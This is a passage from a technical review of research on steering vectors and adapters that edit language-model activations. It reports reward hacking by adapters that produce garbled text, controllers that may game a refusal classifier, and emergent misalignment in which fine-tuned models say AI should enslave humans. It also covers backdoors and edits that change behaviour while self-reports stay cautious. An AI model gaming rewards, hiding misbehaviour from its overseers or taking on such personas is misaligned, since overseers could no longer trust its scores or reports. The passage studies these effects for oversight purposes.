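With the adapter attached, the larger model went from winning a third of its comparisons to almost none, and it solved no mathematics problems. If we treat the judge's preferences as the true reward, both composites did far worse than their base models, as Laidlaw and colleagues' strict definition of reward hacking requires.

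In one sample, the composite with the smaller model was asked about actors who began on Broadway. It ran words together without spaces, scattered bold markers and underscores through the text, switched into Korean or Japanese characters and listed works that don't exist. The adapter's five strongest adjustments were the same for this question as for questions about US state names and 1920s music. The descriptions of those adjustments mention legal terms, document openings and mathematical notation, none of which relate to the three questions.

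Ferrao and colleagues suggest that the features useful for satisfying the preference loss overlap with those needed for mathematics. They may be right, but garbled text could be a simpler explanation for the score of exactly zero on GSM8K, because the grading program might find no number to read. Damaged arithmetic would normally leave a few correct answers.

Scores on TruthfulQA and MMLU, however, went up. Neither test requires the model to write at length, so garbled prose does little harm there. An evaluator that looked only at multiple-choice scores would have approved both composites. The rise on MMLU may not reflect better knowledge. The unedited smaller model scored 30% in this study, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but Cho and colleagues measured 52% for the same model. The low starting score probably came from the way the test was set up, and the adapter may only have made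 the answers easier to grade.

### Barring the exploit

Ferrao and colleagues then trained new adapters that could not adjust the features labelled as style. The larger model's win rate recovered from 0.2% to 5.6%, and its GSM8K score from zero to 18.6%. In the smaller model's samples, most of the spaces came back, along with an ornate tone (one answer opened with "The genesis of American state appellations").

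In the smaller model, though, the GSM8K score fell further, from 7.1% to 2.0%. Ferrao and colleagues attribute the difference to how much the base models rely on these features. In ordinary use, the style features account for about half of the total feature strength in the smaller model but only 16–21% in the larger. Many of the smaller model's "style" features therefore probably serve other purposes too. When the adapter lost access to them, it had to use less suitable features, and the model did worse on long calculations.

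For the larger model, blocking style features raised the final loss only slightly, from 2.46 to 2.62. The adapter had found another way to get nearly the same score, and the composite's win rate was still 29 points below the unedited model's. The adapter may have used style features that the classifier had missed, or features unrelated to style. Blocking a known exploit helps only a little when the controller can get the reward in other ways that also damage the text.

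### Objective or adapter?

Full fine-tuning on the same objective left the larger model's GSM8K score at 77.8%, slightly above where it began. The composite with the adapter had a lower loss than the fully tuned model but solved none of the problems. This suggests that the adapter caused the failure, but full fine-tuning did about as much damage as the adapter to the smaller model, cutting its GSM8K score from 53.5% to 4.4%. The comparison for the larger model was also not exact, because the fully tuned version was a public model that the developers of SimPO had trained separately.

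An earlier version of the smaller adapter reached almost the same loss, 2.60, but kept a GSM8K score of 44%. It used a different feature dictionary, let feature strengths go below zero, and adjusted an average of 360 features per token instead of 95. A composite can therefore satisfy this objective fairly well without losing most of its arithmetic ability. Whether training produces such a composite seems to depend on details of the edit site that have no obvious connection to mathematics.

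Ferrao and colleagues attribute much of the problem to the missing KL penalty. SimPO omits it and relies on a small learning rate to keep the model near its starting point. They trained their smaller adapter at 250 times the learning rate they used for full fine-tuning, although rates for an adapter and a whole network aren't directly comparable. In preliminary runs, lowering the rate made little difference to coherence. They suspect that a KL penalty would have stopped the adapter from pushing features to extremes, but they did not train an adapter with one.

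A KL penalty would probably have prevented the gibberish. The base model gives sentences without spaces a tiny probability, so a composite that wrote them would incur a heavy penalty. The penalty would probably still have allowed a milder tendency to use bullet points. In the worked example, it did little good because extra formatting hardly changes the output probabilities.

### One classifier as reward and judge

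A held-out evaluator exposed the failure of Ferrao and colleagues' adapters. Cho and colleagues had no such evaluator in their safety experiments, so their results are harder to interpret. They trained their feature-picking controller with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits how much a single update can change the policy.

The safety experiment used HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests. The composite wrote 32 tokens in reply to each request, and a small classifier judged whether the reply was a refusal. Each refusal earned a reward of 1. The same classifier judged the replies in the final test, where the refusal rate rose from 41.5% to 49.1%.

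This figure could rise without the composite becoming safer. The controller might have learned to produce text that the classifier mistakes for a refusal, or replies that open with a refusal but comply after the 32nd token. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that part of the gain reflects optimisation against the evaluator, and they call for a separate evaluator.

A different kind of check replaced the learned choice of feature with simpler rules. One rule picked a feature at random, and another picked whichever feature was already most active. Some versions also used masking, which limits the choice to a small starting set plus features that have been active earlier in the same answer. The second column of results comes from BBQ, a test of social bias, on questions whose context doesn't contain the answer.

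| Feature amplified at each token | HarmBench refusals (%) | BBQ, ambiguous questions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.5 | 60.2 |
| Random | 45.4 | 58.4 |
| Random, with masking | 47.0 | 60.2 |
| Most active | 48.0 | 59.9 |
| Learned choice, no masking | 48.7 | 62.6 |
| Learned choice, with masking | 49.1 | 65.9 |

On HarmBench, without any training, random features produced half of the learned controller's gain, and the most active feature produced 86% of it. The controller scored 1.1 points higher than the most active feature, but its score had a standard deviation of 1.6 points across three runs. The unedited model's score had a standard deviation of 9.1 points, which is larger than the controller's whole gain. These results are little evidence that the controller had learned anything specific about refusing.

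Cho and colleagues interpret the random baseline more favourably. They note that random edits, which involve no training on the reward, gained less than the learned controller, and take this as partial evidence that the gain doesn't come only from exploiting the classifier. The inference is weak, because a controller that had learned to refuse or to exploit the classifier's errors would also beat random edits. The random baseline measures how much of the gain any disturbance of this strength can produce, but it can't distinguish a real improvement from a classifier error.

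Their XSTest result is more direct evidence on that question. XSTest consists mainly of harmless requests that sound dangerous, which a good model should answer. The controller trained on HarmBench scored 86.35% on it, exactly the unedited model's score in the main results. The score would have fallen if the controller had made every reply look like a refusal, so this rules out the crudest exploit. However, the same classifier also marked XSTest. A second classifier, or a person reading a few hundred replies, would resolve much of the remaining doubt.

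The need for one grows with the strength of the controller. A version that edited several layers at once raised the HarmBench refusal rate to 87.1%. The edited model may refuse far more harmful requests, but the controller also had more ways to fit the classifier's mistakes.

On BBQ, by contrast, neither simple rule beat the unedited model, while the learned controller gained 5.7 points. The standard deviation was 3.0 points, so the size of the gain is uncertain, but the controller's lead over both rules is clear. The reward on BBQ is agreement with a fixed correct answer, so there is no classifier to fool. The random-edit baseline, which undercut the HarmBench result, supports the BBQ result.

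Reading the feature names in the controller's log is a quick but unreliable way to tell real learning from exploitation. On GSM8K, Cho and colleagues counted how often each feature coincided with a change in the final answer. A feature described as "mathematical expressions or equations", which an auditor reading the log would have preferred, coincided with one correction and ten new mistakes, while a feature for the word "vice" coincided with eleven corrections and four mistakes.

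### Answer formats and opening words

On MMLU, Cho and colleagues' controller raised accuracy by 3.3 points, from 52.1% to 55.4%. The unedited model sometimes replied with an asterisk or a blank instead of one of the four letters, which counts as wrong. In a matched run, restricting the unedited model's output to the letters A to D was enough on its own to raise accuracy from 51.5% to 55.2%. Adding the controller raised it to 55.6%, so only 0.36 points of the controller's gain went beyond fixing the format. That 0.36-point gain comes from a single run and is too small to rely on.

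A controller that gets the model to answer in the required form is useful, and few people would call that cheating. But if a simple restriction on the output works nearly as well, it would be a mistake to attribute the improvement to better knowledge.

The format explanation could also account for how the controllers transferred. The MMLU controller lowered accuracy on GSM8K by about 10 points, whereas the GSM8K controller left MMLU almost unchanged. A controller that pushes the model toward a bare letter could easily disrupt a long calculation, but one that helps with long calculations probably wouldn't disrupt a single-letter answer. It therefore isn't obvious that shortcuts tied to one data set would have done damage in both directions, as Cho and colleagues argue.

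In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained a steering vector at every layer of four models on mathematics, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. They tested 16 combinations of model, training set and test set. The vectors matched or beat full fine-tuning in six combinations and were at most 7 points worse in the other ten. They conclude that reinforcement learning mostly amplifies reasoning skills that the base model already has. They acknowledge that this conclusion assumes a steering vector can only amplify existing features and can't create new ones.

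Format probably contributed here too. A correct final answer earned reward only if it appeared inside a particular typesetting command. One model with 1.5 billion parameters went from 0.6% to 73.8% on GSM8K. A constant added at each layer is unlikely to have taught it that much arithmetic. More likely, the model could already solve many of the problems but seldom presented the answer in the required way.

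The following year, Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2026), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained one vector at a time to study each layer separately. The last layer is the easiest to interpret, because a vector there acts directly on the scores of individual tokens. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised for mathematics, the last-layer vector pointed most strongly toward the token "To". It mostly affected the first token of the answer.

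To test this, Sinii and colleagues removed the vector, added "To" to the end of every prompt and let the model continue. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the gain from the vector. They don't explain why the word helps. Perhaps answers that begin with "To" tend to continue with something like "To solve this, we first", and so lead into a worked solution.

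Changing how the system picks tokens helps nearly as much. The unedited model scored 14.3% when it drew each token at random from its probabilities, as in training, and 24.8% when it always took the most likely token. The last-layer vector reached 29.4% with random draws. Changing the decoding setting alone therefore gained 10.5 points, compared with 15.1 for the vector. The word "To" helped by a similar amount under either setting, so the two changes can be combined.

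The effect was weaker in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, where the favoured opening was "Step". The last-layer vector raised accuracy only from 11.7% to 14.7% when the model sampled its tokens. When the model always took the most likely token, the vector gave almost no gain, and adding "Step" to the prompt worked better. The vector pushes in the same direction at every token, including later ones where this may do harm, whereas the added word directly affects only the opening.

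Even in Qwen, the opening word "To" accounts for only a little over a third of the gain from using vectors at all layers, which reached 42.9%, close to the 43.8% of full fine-tuning. A single vector one layer before the last reached 36.9%, largely through its effect on the final layer's MLP. Besides "To", it favoured words such as "calculations" over "solution" and tokens that begin a code comment. The best single vectors, in the middle layers, reached about 40%, and nobody has found an equally simple substitute for them.

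### Gaming or cheap elicitation

Whether the "To" vector gamed its reward depends on what the reward was for. If the purpose was to get more correct answers, the vector didn't game it. The composite solved more problems, including on benchmarks outside its training data, and a person checking the answers by hand would confirm this. By Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, this can't be reward hacking, since the true reward rose along with the proxy.

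This result is better described as easy elicitation than as gaming. A last-layer vector gets most of its reward by changing how the answer starts, and the theory predicts exactly this when the base model already gives good solutions some of the time. The case for calling it gaming is that researchers often use this kind of training to teach a model to reason, and here the controller got the reward without doing that. This is a fair warning about what the score means, but it applies to the researchers' interpretation more than to the controller.

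Moving vectors between related models gives some evidence of how far the skills were already present. Sinii and colleagues took all-layer vectors from a base Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters and added them to its instruction-tuned version. This produced 94% of the gain that the instruction-tuned version got from its own vectors, which fits the idea that both models share directions for the same skill. Transfer was often much weaker, though, and in the 7-billion-parameter family, vectors from the mathematics model made the instruction-tuned model worse.

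Simple elicitation still matters for oversight. If one extra word adds 10 points to a model's mathematics score, a test of the base model without that word understates what a composite can do. Similarly, a developer might conclude from a test that the base model lacks a dangerous ability, when a controller with only a few thousand parameters could bring it out.

In a small student project from a 2026 reinforcement-learning course at Stanford, a controller plainly gamed its reward. The system isn't strictly a composite, because the controller doesn't edit activations. It chooses among eight actions, such as editing code, running tests and stopping, for a frozen model that repairs faulty programs. One version of the reward gave a point for stopping with all tests passed, plus small bonuses for good habits such as testing after an edit. Four of five training runs solved over 80% of problems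 at first, but all five ended at zero. The controller ran tests on 31% of its steps, compared with 8% under a reward without bonuses, and hardly ever stopped. The students changed the rules so that only the first test after each edit earned a bonus, but the controller still failed. The frozen model alone solved 79% of the problems in a single attempt, slightly more than the best controller.

### What the four checks can miss

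*Switching parts off* shows what a trained controller relies on, but not what training would produce without those parts. In Ferrao and colleagues' smaller model, switching off the style adjustments raised the loss to 5.12, while the adapter trained without them reached 3.90. The method also depends on how well the parts are grouped, and in the larger model the grouping missed some style features.

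*Random-edit baselines* need to match the controller in everything except its choices, above all in the strength of the edit. Cho and colleagues did this by using the same strength for every rule. A random control would also have helped Ferrao and colleagues. They compared the style group with the alignment group, a reasonable substitute in the smaller model because the groups are similar in size. But switching off 15,000 randomly chosen adjustments might also have raised the loss, by an unknown amount.

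*Trivial-explanation baselines* require somebody to think of the explanation. Comparing the last-layer vector's direction with the model's vocabulary was enough to suggest the word "To". A similar comparison reveals much less about the middle-layer vectors, because they pass through many more layers before they reach the output. A gain may therefore have a trivial explanation that nobody has found.

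A *held-out evaluator* is the only one of these checks that can distinguish a real improvement from a higher score that exploits errors in the training reward, and it works only if its own errors are different. Gemini easily gave lower scores to text without spaces. A mild excess of headings and bullet points would be harder to detect, because a language model judge may share the formatting bias of the reward model that labelled the data. Problems with a definite right answer, such as those in GSM8K, avoid this shared bias, but most of what people ask a language model to do can't be checked against a known answer.

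## Experiments on how the base model responds to edits

A composite's output depends on both the edit and how the base model's later layers process it. An overseer can predict an edit's effect only if those layers respond in a regular way. The exception is the last layer, where Sinii and colleagues could read much of a vector's effect from the tokens it favoured.

The simplest prediction treats the response as linear. Let y be some measure of the output, such as the gap between two tokens' scores, and let J hold the rate at which y changes with each number in the activation. For a small edit,

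change in y ≈ J · g(h)

If this approximation held for large edits too, doubling an edit would double its effect, and the effects of two edits would add up. *Sparse Internal Control of Language Models* (Zhang, 2026) uses the approximation to pick a few edits from a library of candidates. The method then runs the full model with those edits and accepts them only if the output is close to the target, outputs on other prompts change little, and the edits are small. Zhang also recommends varying the strength of the edits, applying the opposite edit, and trying new prompts.

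### One direction, four tasks

According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network represents concepts as directions in its activation space. In a common version, adding a direction makes the concept present, and adding a larger multiple makes it more intense. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) gives counterexamples to both parts in commonly used language models.

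In the first experiment, a single vector v steered a model to do four different tasks, each at its own strength and not at the other three. One task was to write with negative sentiment, for example when the user asked for a few sentences about a weekly visit to the corner shop. In the second experiment, two vectors each steered the model to do a different task, but their sum steered it to do an unrelated third task.

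Hewitt found the vectors by gradient descent. The training loss rewarded a high probability for example answers and included a KL penalty.

A small invented example shows how an ordinary network can respond this way. Suppose three units in a later layer read the strength α of the edit, and the layer combines them as

R(α) = ReLU(α) − 2 ReLU(α − 1) + ReLU(α − 2)

This response is zero at α = 0, rises to 1 at α = 1, and is zero again from α = 2 onward. Three more units with higher thresholds could respond only around α = 3, and further sets of units could do the same for other tasks. A unit can also respond only to the sum of two vectors. If each vector adds 1 to the input of a unit that computes ReLU(input − 1.5), the unit activates only when both are present. An MLP has thousands of units, so an optimiser has many thresholds to use.

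One objection is that these vectors are unnatural, since an optimiser found them by searching for strange behaviour, and that they may therefore reveal little about the directions the model itself uses. Hewitt replies that the usual alternatives have no better claim to be natural. An average of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions is also odd, and vectors trained by gradient descent steer better with less loss of quality. Anyone who thinks the distinction matters should define "natural" and show that the definition excludes the counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be truly linear and objects only to relying on linearity in general.

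The reply doesn't settle how models represent concepts, but the objection matters less for composites, because controllers are usually trained by gradient descent too and typical rewards do nothing to encourage natural edits. The experiments don't show how often such vectors arise by accident, because Hewitt's training required four behaviours at once, which most rewards don't do.

A vector that passes an audit at strength 1 may therefore have a different kind of effect at strength 2. Two controllers that each pass alone also need to be tested together. Most steering vectors seem more predictable than Hewitt's, since in Yang and colleagues' tests the wanted behaviour generally grew with strength, as did the damage. At low strengths, some edits improved scores on unrelated tests. Reversing the direction removed or reversed those gains, so they came from the particular direction and not from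 disturbance in general.

### Edits through a dormant pathway

A predictable edit may still work in an unexpected way. Researchers often look for the direction that carries a piece of information by patching. They run the model on input A, record how far its activation extends along a unit vector v, and impose that value while the model runs on input B:

h_B → h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that the model can then behave as though B had the property copied from A even if v is not where the model stores that property.

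Makelov and colleagues' smallest example is a network that copies its input. It turns the number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and computes its output as 0 times the first, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third. The first value doesn't affect the output. The second could, but it is always zero, so they call it dormant. Only the third value carries x to the output.

Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in the value from x = 5 along the direction halfway between the first two hidden values. The hidden state changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, exactly what the network outputs for x = 5. The patch works even though it doesn't change the third hidden value, which normally carries the signal. It works because the first hidden value depends on the input and the second can change the output.

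Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, on sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to". The model normally continues with "Mary", partly by tracking which name came first. Earlier research had found that the MLP in layer 8 plays no significant part in this. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction in that MLP and one in the residual stream to make the model treat the names as if their order were reversed. They tested both directions on sentences with new names, objects and places.

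In the table, a shift of 100% removes the model's average preference for the correct name, and a larger shift reverses it. The "unread part" of the MLP direction is the part that cannot affect the MLP's output. For the residual-stream direction, it is the part that three attention heads central to this task do not read.

| What the patch replaces | Shift in preference (%) | Model chooses the wrong name (%) |
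|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Trained MLP direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Trained MLP direction, unread part removed | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| Trained residual direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Trained residual direction, unread part removed | 127.5 | 63.1 |

Makelov and colleagues found that replacing the whole MLP activation slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct answer, yet replacing one direction inside it removed almost half of that preference. Most of this effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that doesn't affect the MLP's output. A direction in the residual stream kept most of its effect under the same test, which suggests that it carries the information. They also replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers and still found a direction with a stronger effect than the one in the trained MLP.

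Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and see these results as ordinary facts about information spread over many units. They also argue that the MLP experiment found nothing worth explaining, because the model chose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, although it does the original task correctly over 90% of the time. Their replication gave about the same figures, 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream.

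Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components usually contribute to an answer. The unedited model favours the correct name by about 33 to 1. A shift of 46.7% reduces those odds to about 6 to 1, which rarely changes the answer but is a large effect for one direction in one MLP.

Wu and colleagues also argue that the test for illusions rejects good directions. In the copying network, the third hidden value, with direction (0, 0, 1), genuinely carries the input to the output. Removing the part of this direction that doesn't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that vector gives 1.8 instead of 5. But this result depends on the vector's length. Makelov and colleagues define a patch with a vector of length one, and rescaling (0, 0.4, 0.2) to that length restores the full output of 5, whereas Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to make the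 discrepancy larger. After rescaling, the illusory direction also passes the test, because a network with a single output depends on only one direction in its hidden values. The copying network therefore can't show whether the test is sound, and the GPT-2 results are better evidence.

Wu and colleagues make a stronger criticism of a second experiment. There, Makelov and colleagues trained a separate direction in GPT-2 XL for each pair of facts, for instance to make the model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Wu and colleagues point out that a direction trained and tested on the same pair may simply make the model return one answer.

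The two groups agree that an optimised edit can change behaviour through a mechanism the unedited model doesn't use. They disagree about whether that mechanism counts as part of the model's own structure. An overseer needs to know only that the mechanism exists, because a controller that makes a model more honest might not be acting on whatever the base model normally uses to track honesty.

This concern applies more to some controllers than others. A steering vector's edit is fixed, so any part of it that the next step doesn't read has no effect, though the edit can still push on a dormant direction. A rank-1 adapter's edit has the form (b·h)a, so it can read one direction and write to another, much as the patch does. Makelov and colleagues show that a well-known method for editing facts, which makes a rank-1 change to one MLP's weights, is often close to an edit along a single direction.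 When they removed the part of that direction that the next step doesn't read, the edit's success score fell below 0.001 out of a maximum of 1. This helps explain why such edits work even in layers that don't seem to store the fact.

### Many edits for one behaviour

The model's behaviour also doesn't uniquely determine the edit that produced it. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that large families of steering vectors have indistinguishable effects, even to someone with full access to the layer. Under the linear approximation, if J·d = 0 for some nonzero vector d, then v and v + d have the same effect on y, at least when both are small. Many such vectors d exist when there are thousands of dimensions and only a few measured behaviours.

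In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla broke down steering vectors for 950 concepts into sparse autoencoder features. Across four steering methods and five layers of the 2-billion-parameter Gemma-2, the intended concept's features appeared among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time, no better than chance. The autoencoder may be partly at fault, since it might not have a clean feature for every concept. Either way, the result makes it harder for an auditor to use feature names to read a controller, because a list of features can omit the behaviour a vector was made to produce.

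### Small edits and broad changes of character

The edits described so far did roughly what their makers intended, though in odd ways. In emergent misalignment, training a model on one narrow behaviour changes it much more widely. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. They then asked it open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. On a selected set of these questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. In some, it said that AI should enslave humans. The effect disappeared when the requests in the training data included the explanation that the flawed code was for a security class.

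Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, looked for the smallest change that would cause emergent misalignment. They trained adapters on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports. Up to 40% of the answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, and 99% were coherent. A single rank-1 adapter in one layer of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model also produced misaligned answers, but at a lower rate of roughly 10–20%. Such an adapter always pushes the layer's activations in the same direction and varies only the strength, so it is close to a steering vector.

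An ordinary steering vector can also cause misalignment. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the same group took a misaligned model's average activation on misaligned answers and subtracted its average on aligned ones. Adding the difference to the original model's activations caused misalignment in up to about half of its answers. Removing that direction from other models, including ones trained on different data and with larger adapters, suppressed much of their misalignment, so separate training runs had apparently produced much the same direction.

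Researchers at OpenAI reached a similar conclusion by another method in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature associated with morally dubious characters in the training text. Turning it up made the original model misaligned, and turning it down in the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour.

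The medical examples could in principle have taught the model only to give bad medical advice. In *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) obtained this narrow solution, but they had to add a KL penalty on answers in other subjects. Without the penalty, training produced general misalignment. The general solution achieved a lower loss than the narrow one for an edit of the same size, and random changes to the edit degraded it less. Its direction also affected the model's predictions on ordinary pretraining text more, which suggests that the base model already used that direction.

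A plausible reason is that the narrow solution must confine the bad advice to medicine as well as produce it. A steering vector can't do the confining, so the base model's later layers have to do all of it.

These results make the theory's claim about the base model's repertoire more specific. Training only on medical questions can't distinguish a model that is bad at everything from one that is bad only at medicine, because both give the same answers. The loss is lower for whichever takes a smaller edit, which depends on the directions pretraining left in the base model. So the reward can explain a composite's behavior on the training questions while the base model determines its behavior on all others. Even an auditor who knows the reward exactly still needs to test the composite on subjects far from the training subject.

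It is less clear how far this amounts to the composite having a goal. Most of the evidence comes from answers to single questions, and more than half of those answers remain ordinary even in the most affected models. The small adapters learned from written examples of bad advice, whereas a controller trained on a reward would find the same direction only if bad advice, or something the base model associates with it, earned a higher score. This kind of misalignment is therefore a concern with rewards that favour deceptive or careless answers, but much less so with a reward for correct arithmetic.

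### Damage away from the target

Most side effects are less dramatic than a change of character. The loss of mathematical ability in Ferrao and colleagues' composites is an extreme example. Most edits cause smaller losses across several abilities. These losses often grow when users write in a language other than English, as Yang and colleagues found with HyperSteer. The table shows five more of the methods they tested on the smaller Gemma-2 model, with each quality scored out of 2. "Other" is the average for the four other languages they tested.

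| Method | Gain in wanted behaviour, English / other | Loss of relevance, English / other | Loss of fluency, English / other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request in the prompt | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| LoRA adapter | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 |
| RePS | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.48 / 0.82 | 0.17 / 0.43 |
| Difference of averages | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 |

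A-PSR adds learned vectors at every layer and varies their strength from token to token. RePS trains its edit on preferences. In all five rows, the wanted behaviour barely changed with the language, but relevance fell further in the other languages. Yang and colleagues compared 13 methods. Relevance fell further in the other languages for 11 of them, and fluency did for 9.

A developer who tracked only the behaviour the controller was built to produce would miss this pattern and conclude that the controller worked equally well in every language. The method that subtracts average activations, often the first one people try, had the smallest benefit in the table and did more than twice as much damage outside English. Yang and colleagues find more generally that edits derived from averages or ready-made features have a worse balance of benefit and harm than trained ones. They suggest this is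 because training adjusts an edit according to its effects, whereas averaging does not.

SteeringSafety, a benchmark by Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026), steers a model on one safety-related behaviour and measures the effects on others, across nine areas in its latest version. An earlier version, from 2025, tested three open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Social behaviours such as flattery were the most vulnerable, with some scores worsening by up to 76%. Steering a model to change how often it made things up also unpredictably shifted the political views it expressed. The side effects depended on the combination of method, model and target, so a good result for one combination is weak evidence about another.

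Steering can also damage a model without achieving its main purpose. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to disable backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger. Pushing along a direction that earlier research had used to detect such models worked no better than pushing along random directions. No single push disabled the backdoor throughout a family of related models without breaking them. A direction built from the trigger did better, but a user who suspects a backdoor wouldn't normally know the trigger.

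Harabor and colleagues also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to written answers, as they did with Ferrao and colleagues' adapters. Tests for side effects should therefore include long answers that someone reads.

### Whether the model notices

A large language model processes its own earlier text and internal states, so an edit could affect what it reports or lead it to correct itself. Lindsey (2025) tested the first possibility in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. He added a vector for a concept, such as text in capital letters, to a Claude model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Claude Opus 4.1 performed best, reporting the injection and naming the concept in about 20% of trials at the layer and strength that worked best. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one.

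In some successful trials the model reported an injection before writing anything about the concept, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own answer. But the model missed about four edits in five, even under the best conditions and with a question that described what to look for. A composite's failure to mention its controller is therefore almost no evidence that the controller is harmless or switched off.

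*Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues, 2026) examined the second possibility by steering models toward a topic unrelated to the user's question. Llama 3.3 70B sometimes stopped partway through its answer, wrote that it had gone off topic and began a better answer, although the steering was still active. Smaller models did so less often. The researchers found 26 sparse autoencoder features that respond to off-topic text, and switching them off reduced the rate of fresh attempts by 25%. Telling the model to monitor itself quadrupled the rate.

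The model could make these corrections without detecting the edit itself, since it could be reacting to the irrelevant text it has just written. Either way, the first few tokens of an answer can misrepresent an edit's effect. If the model's fresh attempts lower a controller's reward during training, the controller might learn edits that avoid triggering them. These experiments don't test that, because they used fixed features.

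An edit may also affect a model's self-description and its behavior differently. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) applied the same edit at the same strength while a model answered questionnaires about risk and while it performed risk-taking tasks. They compared nine methods for making steering vectors on four open models. The directions that changed what the models said about their risk-taking were largely separate from those that changed what they did. A controller could therefore make a composite much more reckless while its questionnaire answers stayed nearly as cautious as before.

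*Steering Might Stop Working Soon* predicts that resistance could grow quickly. It compares resistance to models' awareness of being tested, which went from first signs to a serious research problem in about a year and a half. The difference between Llama 3.3 and smaller models is consistent with the prediction, but these models differ in many ways besides size, and the essay asks for better experiments on larger models. If the prediction is right, an edit that works on today's base model may have a weaker or different effect on its successor, so a developer who moves a controller to a new model would have to measure its effects again.

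## Experiments on limiting what the controller can do

When Ferrao and colleagues barred their adapter from editing style features, training lowered its loss in other ways. Researchers have also tested more general limits, which restrict how far a composite may depart from the base model without listing prohibited actions.

### A budget on changes in behaviour

Because edits of equal length can have very different effects, Poupart and colleagues set the strength of their steering vectors by how much they change the probabilities of a game-playing network's actions. They start from the same kind of Fisher matrix that Entesari and colleagues use:

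F = average of s sᵀ, where s = ∇ₕ log π(a | o)

Here o is what the network observes and a is an action drawn from its probabilities π. The vector s gives the rate at which the log-probability of that action changes with each number in the activation h. For a direction v, the quantity vᵀFv is the average of (s·v)², so it is large when a small step along v changes the probabilities a lot. Adding αv to the activation then moves the action probabilities by a KL divergence of about ½α²vᵀFv. If ε is the largest acceptable divergence, setting the two equal gives the strength:

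α = √(2ε / vᵀFv)

With ε = 0.1, a sensitive direction with vᵀFv = 0.8 gets a strength of 0.5, and a less sensitive one with vᵀFv = 0.05 gets a strength of 2. The calculation takes little compute because it needs only the single number vᵀFv for the chosen direction.

The main test was a small grid in which the network can reach its goal by an upper or a lower route. When Poupart and colleagues chose the vector's strength by trial on separate runs, it raised the probability of the preferred upper route from 0.43 to 0.82. With the formula and a budget of 0.1, the probability reached 0.80. They gave the same budget to LoRA, full fine-tuning and ReFT, which trains a low-rank edit to the activations. They repeated the comparison in simulated football, with a reward for completed passes.

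| Method | Numbers trained (grid) | Upper route (grid) | Measured KL (grid) | Completed passes per match (football) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | – | 0.43 | – | 6.0 |
| Policy gradient vector | 32 | 0.80 | 0.097 | 29.8 |
| ReFT | 66 | 0.77 | 0.097 | 16.0 |
| LoRA | 76 | 0.75 | 0.138 | 32.0 |
| Full fine-tuning | 484 | 0.83 | 0.091 | 4.8 |

On the grid, the four methods differ by little more than their variation between training runs. LoRA overshot the budget because vᵀFv was close to zero for one of its fitted changes. Dividing by that value gave a very large strength, but the approximation behind the formula holds only for small edits. The formula can therefore fail badly on directions that look harmless.

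In football, all the methods stayed close to the budget, with a measured KL of 0.10 to 0.12, but their effects on the game differed greatly. Although the number of passes varied widely between matches, fine-tuning clearly achieved much less than the vector or LoRA. A random edit with about the same KL produced 5.6 passes. The budget limits how much behaviour changes but not what changes, which depends on the direction of the edit.

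Edits applied together can also exceed the sum of their separate budgets. Poupart and colleagues fitted three vectors to a chess network, one per tactic, each with a KL budget of 0.1. Applying all three together gave a KL of 0.69. By the approximation above, three unrelated edits would give 0.3 and three identical ones 0.9, so these edits overlapped heavily.

The budget is also an average over situations. One version of the grid vector, fitted from one example of each route, raised the probability of heading up at the fork from 0.42 to 0.73 but barely changed the probabilities at most other squares. A good edit should do that here, but a harmful edit could concentrate its effect in the same way. None of these networks was a language model, where a divergence of 0.1 per token could add up to 20 over a 200-token answer.

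### Capping an activation

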